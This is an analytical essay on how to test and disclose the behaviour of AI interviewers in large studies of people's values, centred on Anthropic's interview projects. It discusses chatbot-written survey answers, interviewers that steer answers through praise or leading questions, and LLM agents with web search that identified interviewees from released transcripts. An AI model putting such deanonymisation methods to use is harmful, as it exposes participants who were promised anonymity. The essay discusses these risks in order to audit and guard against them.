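In interviews about values, people who get help from a chatbot may be a greater problem than autonomous agents. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes and pasting in surveys of 250 people. They found no browser agents. They suspected that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk had used a model to help write open answers, but could not confirm who had. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That figure is an upper limit, because people also copy text for innocent reasons.

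Anthropic's participants came through their own Claude accounts rather than a paid panel, so they had little financial reason to have an AI agent answer for them, but they did have a chatbot at hand that could polish their answers. In Su and colleagues' study, three of the 46 participants submitted core answers that a language model had rewritten, one of them after dictating the originals. Xu and Malkin review research that found model-written answers tend to be longer, more positive and less varied than those people write. Such answers may be easy for an AI interviewer to follow up and for a classifier to code. If a model wrote 5% of the answers, and 60% of those mentioned autonomy compared with 20% of the answers people wrote, the study would record a rate of 22%. That shift is small, but it is about 14 times the standard error that a study of 80,000 people would report.

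### What qualitative researchers object to

Cotter and colleagues argue that a researcher comes to understand someone through the conversation, using tone and demeanour as well as words, and continues to interpret it afterwards, rather than extracting "ready-made insights" from them. Better classifiers and better samples would not satisfy this objection. What the two people have in common also affects what they say. For example, someone who grew up poor may talk more freely about debt with an interviewer from a similar background. A model has no such background, but it can still pick up assumptions from its developers and the text it was trained on.

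This objection applies to coding as much as to interviewing. A qualitative researcher might treat a participant's contradiction as the most important part of the transcript, while a classifier has to reduce it to one or two labels. Anthropic tried to preserve such tensions, and found that people who valued emotional support from AI were three times more likely than others to fear becoming dependent on it. Part of this link could arise because talkative participants mention more benefits and more harms. Anthropic replies that if the structure of the interview were responsible, the link should be about equally strong for every pair of benefits and harms, but it ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times. This is a good argument that the tension over emotional support is real, but it gives less support to the weakest pairs.

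Another reply, from a reader named Fadi Najadat, accepted the main point of the article by Cotter and colleagues but asked how human researchers could ever conduct 80,000 interviews in dozens of languages. They could not, but many qualitative researchers would answer that they don't need to. Researchers who want to understand how a few kinds of people make sense of AI may learn more from 50 long conversations than from thousands of short ones. But a large number of interviews is useful for counting how many people hold each view, if the sample and the coding are sound.

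The two approaches could also check each other. Without seeing the transcripts, experienced interviewers could talk at length with 50 people the AI had already interviewed and write their own account of what each person values. Each participant would then read that account and the model's, edited to a similar length and style and presented in random order, and mark what was wrong or missing in each. If the human accounts were clearly better, the participants' corrections would show what the AI interviews had missed and what the classifier had lost.

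## Testing and disclosing how an AI interviewer behaves

Researchers cannot tell from a finished set of transcripts how much the interviewer influenced the answers. To find out, they have to build comparisons into the study, and they can make the first ones before inviting any participants.

### Before the first participant

Once a team has fixed the model version, had the translations reviewed and set up its checks on individual turns, it can test the interviewer on simulated respondents. Researchers decide what each respondent values, let the interviewer question it, and check whether the final summary names the right value. A simulated respondent can be a script with a prepared answer to each core question, or a language model acting out a description, which can also answer unforeseen follow-up questions. The platform described in *AInterviewer* supports both.

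Suppose a team runs 400 such interviews. Half the simulated people care most about family and half about work, and some in each half begin by talking about the other topic. The system records 20 of the 200 family-minded people as caring most about work, but only 4 of the 200 work-minded people as caring most about family. It is right 94% of the time, but most of its errors overcount work-minded people, so an evenly divided population would appear 54% work-minded. To find the source of the imbalance, the team can have the coding model classify the written descriptions of the simulated people without an interview. If the imbalance disappears, the interviewer probably caused it.

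*InterviewPlayground* simulates participants in more detail. Each has a short biography and a low, medium or high level of six traits, such as memory, talkativeness and willingness to disclose sensitive things. A model also invents 200 memories for each participant, only six of which contain what the interviewer is looking for. For each question, the software retrieves the five memories closest to it, with some random noise to imitate forgetting, and a model writes the reply. An interviewer that asks vague questions may therefore never reach the useful memories.

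The researchers compared these simulations with their 15 studies of real people. Across 12 measures, including the number of leading questions, the average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.86. The correlation was lower for participants' comfort (0.60) and overall experience (0.67). The simulation also reproduced a fault in one interviewer, which kept repeating itself. A real participant and a simulated one both complained about having to answer the same question five or six times.

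That is good evidence that simulation can expose a badly designed interviewer cheaply. However, each correlation is based on only 15 points, so a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.95. All five interviewers ran on GPT-5.4 mini, so the studies compared instructions and software rather than models. The researchers also set the simulated participants' traits to match what the real participants had reported about themselves. A team testing before fieldwork could only guess those traits.

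Simulated respondents can also help to choose questions. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of people from their answers to a 2025 local survey. They registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them, so the model could not have memorised the results. The predicted ranking of the questions by average answer had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual ranking. But a simulation can rank questions well and still get every average wrong. Most value studies will also have no earlier survey of the same population from which to build simulations.

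### What simulated respondents leave out

Researchers can use simulated interviews to count leading questions, but they need real participants to measure how much an interviewer changes people's answers. A model playing a woman who values independence has no view of its own for the interviewer to change. If it accepts a misleading paraphrase, that shows how one language model responds to another, and it may accept the paraphrase because the two models had similar training.

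Simulated participants also express discomfort differently from real ones. In the real studies, people who were reluctant to discuss subjects such as discrimination often didn't say so during the interview but complained in the survey afterwards. Simulated participants tended to say that they didn't want to talk about the subject, so the interviewer moved on. A team that relied on the simulation would therefore overestimate how well its interviewer responds to discomfort.

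*InterviewPlayground* leaves out hostile respondents and people with mental or physical impairments, so human testers need to play some of these parts. Wuttke and colleagues had assistants pose as difficult respondents and gave them a checklist of undesirable behaviour to look for. In other pre-tests, the voice interviewer sometimes cut people off while they were still thinking, so the team adjusted its timing.

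Testers should also play a participant in distress. The participant in *anthropic research subject #80,508* described a period of mental ill health, although the interviewer had asked people not to share health details. Any study that asks people what matters to them will receive such disclosures. *AInterviewer* reports that its platform cannot yet flag mentions of self-harm for professional help and is suitable only for highly controlled settings.

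Human reviewers should then read a random sample of the interviewer's turns from the test interviews. If they find no praise in 300 turns, each from a different interview, they can be 95% confident that the interviewer praises people in fewer than about 1% of turns. For *n* turns with no praise, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. Because the testers knew they were testing, reviewers should repeat this check on the first few hundred real interviews before the rest begin.

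The team should also publish in advance what would count as failure. Wuttke and colleagues registered several criteria for success, including that participants would rate the interviewer above the midpoint of the scale and that the interview would not score much worse than the questionnaire. Their study met nearly all of these criteria, which concern how people felt about the interview. A study of values also needs a criterion for whether the interviewer steers people's answers, for instance that no published percentage differs by more than three points between two reasonable interviewers.

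### Random assignment during fieldwork

Testing that criterion requires assigning participants at random. A thorough design would have six groups:

- the main interviewer;
- the same model with different instructions;
- another developer's model with the original instructions;
- that other model with the different instructions;
- a fixed questionnaire with open text boxes;
- an unrelated task.

Everyone would also complete the questionnaires from the before-and-after test of values, including the one some weeks later. Researchers would need answers to the same questions from everyone to compare people who were interviewed with those who were not.

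To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where *p* is the share who hold the value. For a difference of three points around 50%, this comes to about 4,360. Six groups of that size would need 26,160 people, about a third of the participants in Anthropic's December 2025 study. If researchers test each of the other five groups against the main interviewer, they should use a stricter level of significance to avoid false alarms. At the 1% level, each group needs about 6,490 people, or 38,900 in all.

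Researchers could also keep most people with the main interviewer. If nearly 70,000 of the 80,508 had the main interview, researchers would need only about 2,250 people in each of the other groups to detect a three-point difference from the main group at the 5% level, because the large group adds almost no random error to the comparison. Together, the smaller groups would make up only 14% of the sample. However, a difference between two of the smaller groups would have to exceed four points for researchers to have the same chance of detecting it.

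A three-point target suits values that about half of people hold. For a value that only 10% mention, a three-point shift would be a serious distortion, so a one-point target might be better. That would take about 14,100 people per group, which limits such a study to two or three large groups.

The later measurement requires a much larger starting sample. In Anthropic's wellbeing study, only 28.5% of participants took part again after six months. At the same return rate, a group would need to start with 15,300 people to end with 4,360, and six such groups would need about 92,000. Researchers could limit the follow-up to the most important groups or pay people to return.

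Dropouts can also bias the comparison. If an impatient interviewer drives away the people who care most about being heard, those who remain will differ from the other groups even if the interviewer has changed nobody's mind. Researchers should therefore report results for everyone they assigned, including those who dropped out. Answers to the questions asked at the start show how the dropouts differed, and a follow-up can include them.

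Participants also need a way to raise problems during the interview. In the human studies for *InterviewPlayground*, they could press a button to report a harmful or offensive question. This instructed the interviewer to change its line of questioning and sent a record to the research team. Such a button can stop an obvious fault from reaching thousands of people, but it cannot replace the random comparison, because people rarely recognise steering.

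### Small language groups

Three points is an unrealistic target for most languages. The table shows the smallest shift that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting within one language if they split its speakers evenly between two interviewers and about half the speakers hold the value.

| People interviewed in the language | People per interviewer | Smallest detectable shift |
|---|---|---|
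| 8,720 | 4,360 | 3 points |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 500 | 9 points |
| 300 | 150 | 16 points |
| 100 | 50 | 28 points |

The December study averaged 1,150 people per language, but a few languages must account for most of the total, so many others have far fewer. Fixed questionnaires have the same problem. Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans has a margin of error of 0.6 points nationally but 9.1 points for Wyoming.

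Researchers therefore need a different design for small languages. If only 2.8% of participants went to each alternative group, a language with 300 speakers would have about eight people in each. It would be better to use just two interviewers and split the speakers evenly between them. Even then, detecting a 10-point shift would take about 785 people in total. Researchers could also combine ten languages of 300 speakers each to detect an average shift of about five points. But an interviewer that pushed answers up in some languages and down in others could pass that test, because the shifts would cancel out.

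Detecting a three-point difference between the interviewer's effects in two languages would take about 34,900 people, four times as many as detecting a three-point effect in one language. Few pairs of languages have that many participants. For the rest, native speakers who read the transcripts will provide better evidence than any statistical test.

### After fieldwork

People who do not work for the developer should code a random sample of the transcripts without knowing which interviewer conducted them. They and any coding model need the option of recording that the participant expressed no clear value. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which gives guidance on analysing ordinary Claude conversations, warns that if researchers ask Claude to judge every conversation, it will do so even when there is no relevant evidence. If asked about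 users' attitudes to running, for example, it might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes exercise.

Researchers can next compare interview participants with a probability sample, which is a group selected at random from the population. They can ask participants a few closed questions from an existing survey and see how far the answers differ. Gallup's World Poll is a promising source because it is measuring attitudes to AI in more than 140 countries in 2026, as Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. Gallup's partner in this work is Microsoft, which also sells AI, so this benchmark has a commercial sponsor too. Anthropic's American survey is less suitable because it used an online panel.

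The publication should include the interviewer's full instructions, the interview guide, the exact model version and settings, and the coding rules. *AInterviewer* lets researchers share a study's entire configuration.

Readers also need to know how many people saw the invitation, started, stopped and finished. Wuttke and colleagues published a diagram showing how their sample shrank from 1,039 people to 571. Suppose that 60% of those who remained had expressed some value. Depending on the views of the missing 45%, the true share among everyone assigned could be from 33% to 78%. The extremes are unlikely, but a reader who saw only the final 571 would not know that anyone was missing. The main text of Anthropic's December report gives the number of people who took the interview, but not the number who saw the invitation or gave up.

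### What Anthropic has released

Anthropic has published more than most companies would, but different material from each project.

| Project | What outsiders received | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with 1,250 professionals | Transcripts, with some details removed | How the interviewer probed, praised and led people |
| December 2025 study of 80,508 users | A report, a searchable wall of quotations and a method appendix | Definitions, totals and selected answers |
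| 2026 programme for outside researchers | Totals and descriptions drawn from ordinary Claude conversations | How people use Claude, but nothing about the interviewer |

The pilot transcripts are the most useful evidence for judging an interviewer. Anyone could count the leading questions in them without Anthropic's help. In its report on the pilot, Anthropic based its evaluation on the opinions of participants, who were paid workers from online platforms. Of these participants, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, but a pleasant interviewer that praises everyone might score just as well.

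Readers can examine the categories published for the December study and browse what people said. The appendix covers methods, limitations and some further analysis. But the quotations appear without the questions that prompted them, so readers can't use them to measure how much the interviewer steered the answers.

Anthropic (2026) describes a different kind of openness, a programme for outside researchers. Groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each designed a study of about 250,000 Claude conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only totals and short descriptions. Anthropic had a contractual right to review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company.

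Extending this arrangement to interviews would be an improvement, but it would not be enough to audit an interviewer. Nobody reads the conversations, so mistakes in the questions are hard to catch. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading descriptions. An auditor who asked Claude to count its own leading questions would have the same problem, and would also be relying on the model being audited.

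### Why not publish every transcript

Releasing every transcript would show how the interviewer behaved, but it could also reveal who was interviewed, as happened in the pilot. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the pilot's 125 transcripts from scientists. A model judged that 24 of them mentioned published work, and an AI agent with web search then looked for it. Li confirmed the specific publication in six cases. Some were dissertations, which have a single author and so identify the person interviewed. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

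In several cases, the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details that together made the project recognisable. Good follow-up questions ask for specific details, the kind that identify people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a second team's attempt to identify participants from the same transcripts, covering 33 scientists who had discussed their past research.

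Scientists are unusually easy to trace because they publish their work, so these rates do not apply to 80,508 ordinary users. But being identified could do more harm to someone who has criticised an employer or described an illness. Li told Anthropic about the results the day after the release and asked it to take the transcripts down and seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called its removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the interviewer had told the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, which a participant could reasonably have taken as a promise of anonymity.

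Publishing only the interviewer's turns would still reveal participants' answers, because the interviewer restates them. It would be safer to give a small group of auditors access to a random sample of full transcripts on a secure system, with the participants' permission. The auditors could publish counts of praise, leading questions and coding errors, along with short examples that the participants had approved.

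Even totals can reveal a single person's answer. If a study reports that 70% of a group of 100 felt little frustration and 29% felt a moderate amount, anyone can work out that one person felt a lot. In the programme for outside researchers, Anthropic left out groups below a minimum size. It also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the results, and the team identified nobody.

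That result depends partly on each study using a separate sample of conversations. According to the appendix, Anthropic would reconsider the risks if it followed the same people over time. The terms for interviews after 23 March 2026 already allow this, because they let Anthropic analyse all of a person's interviews together.

### Who should run the study

A developer that uses its own model to interview its users about AI has an interest in every stage. It chooses the questions, conducts the interviews, codes the answers and decides what to publish. It can then cite the results as evidence of what the public wants when it trains its next model or argues about regulation. Even an honest team may scrutinize a surprising complaint more closely than surprising praise if it expects people to value its product.

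There is also a case for letting the company do this research itself. Only the developer can easily invite users in 159 countries, and keeping the answers in-house means fewer people see them. The developer can also connect what people say with what they do, and act on the results without persuading anyone else. Outside research is slower, and Anthropic found its pilot programme demanding to run because of repeated privacy and legal reviews. The December report also includes many unflattering findings, such as that 19% of participants said AI had not delivered what they wanted.

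An independent body would have an advantage in public trust that the company can't gain by changing the interviewer. In Anthropic's American survey, 15% of people trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. People who distrust a company may refuse its interview or say less in it, so the company would miss the views it most needs to hear. An independent body could also use several developers' models, and would have no reason to prefer one interpretation of an ambiguous answer.

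Outsiders have biases too. University researchers may want striking results, and a body that depends on a company for access may avoid offending it. In Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation* (2026), Kelley Cotter says that Anthropic seemed to "misunderstand (or misconstrue)" qualitative research. A critic with that view would probably design a very different study, and that design would need the same scrutiny.

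The company could send the invitations and pay a fixed sum in advance, while an independent body writes the guide, assigns people to interviewers, holds the transcripts and publishes the results without needing approval. Anthropic's programme already has the freedom to publish, but the company chose groups it knew and trusted, paid for the analysis and made the final decision about which data to share. Handing over those decisions would matter more than changing who writes the report. The company could still run its own quick interviews to improve its products, as long as it did not present them as a measure of public values.

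### Professional codes and law

Professional codes cover much of what researchers should disclose, although they bind only those who have accepted them. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires members who publish results to name the sponsor, give the exact wording of the questions and explain how they recruited people and collected the data. The wording requirement is hard to meet when a model writes most of the questions during the conversation. The nearest equivalent is to publish the core questions and the model's full instructions, together with a random sample of follow-ups.

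The international code of ESOMAR, a market and opinion research association, and the International Chamber of Commerce requires researchers bound by it to keep research separate from marketing aimed at participants. Anthropic's privacy policy for interview participants does not make this separation. It lists promoting the company's services among the purposes for which Anthropic may use study data.

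In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to information that reveals political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or health. An organisation needs a legal basis to use any personal data. To use these kinds of information, it must also meet at least one further condition, such as having the person's explicit consent or doing scientific research under a law that provides safeguards.

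Anthropic's policy cites three grounds for processing personal data, which are consent where the company has asked for it, scientific research, and the company's legitimate interests. It cites the same three for research that includes training models. Under the GDPR, legitimate interests can be a general basis for processing data, but they don't meet the extra conditions for sensitive data such as religious beliefs. So if a participant explains that their faith makes them wary of AI, the company needs explicit consent or a valid research exemption to use that answer.

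The clearest approach is to ask separately for permission to record moral and political views, to train models on them, and to share or publish them. People should be able to agree to recording and refuse the other uses. They also need to know what happens if they change their minds, since a company can delete a transcript much more easily than it can remove what a model has learned from it.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but removing names alone rarely makes a transcript anonymous. According to Anthropic's appendix, draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board set three tests: whether the data single out a person, whether anyone can link them to other information about that person, and whether they support a specific conclusion about an individual. The transcripts that Li matched to publications would fail at least the second test.

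Whether research needs ethics review depends on who does it. In the United States, the federal rules on research with people mainly cover studies that federal agencies conduct or fund. University teams usually need approval from a review board even when those rules don't apply, as Wuttke and colleagues did in Germany and the *InterviewPlayground* team did for its human studies. A company that interviews its own users with its own money may face no such requirement.

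Legal duties to reveal that an interviewer is an AI vary more. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this requirement. California's narrower 2018 law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so it does not cover most research. For telephone interviews, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on automated calls, which generally requires the consent of the person called.

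Researchers should always tell participants that the interviewer is an AI, because those who find out later may want to withdraw, and because people answer a machine differently. The wording should be identical in every group with an AI interviewer, or the disclosure itself could cause differences between the groups.

Anthropic's December interviewer met this standard by introducing itself as an AI from Anthropic in its first sentence. It was less direct about how the company would use the answers. In the transcript in *anthropic research subject #80,508*, the interviewer's opening message told the participant that responses would "help shape how we think about AI in everyday life". It mentioned using the findings to build Claude only in its closing message, after the participant's last answer. This was in the study's FAQ at the start, but many people do not read such pages, and the greeting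 could easily have included it.
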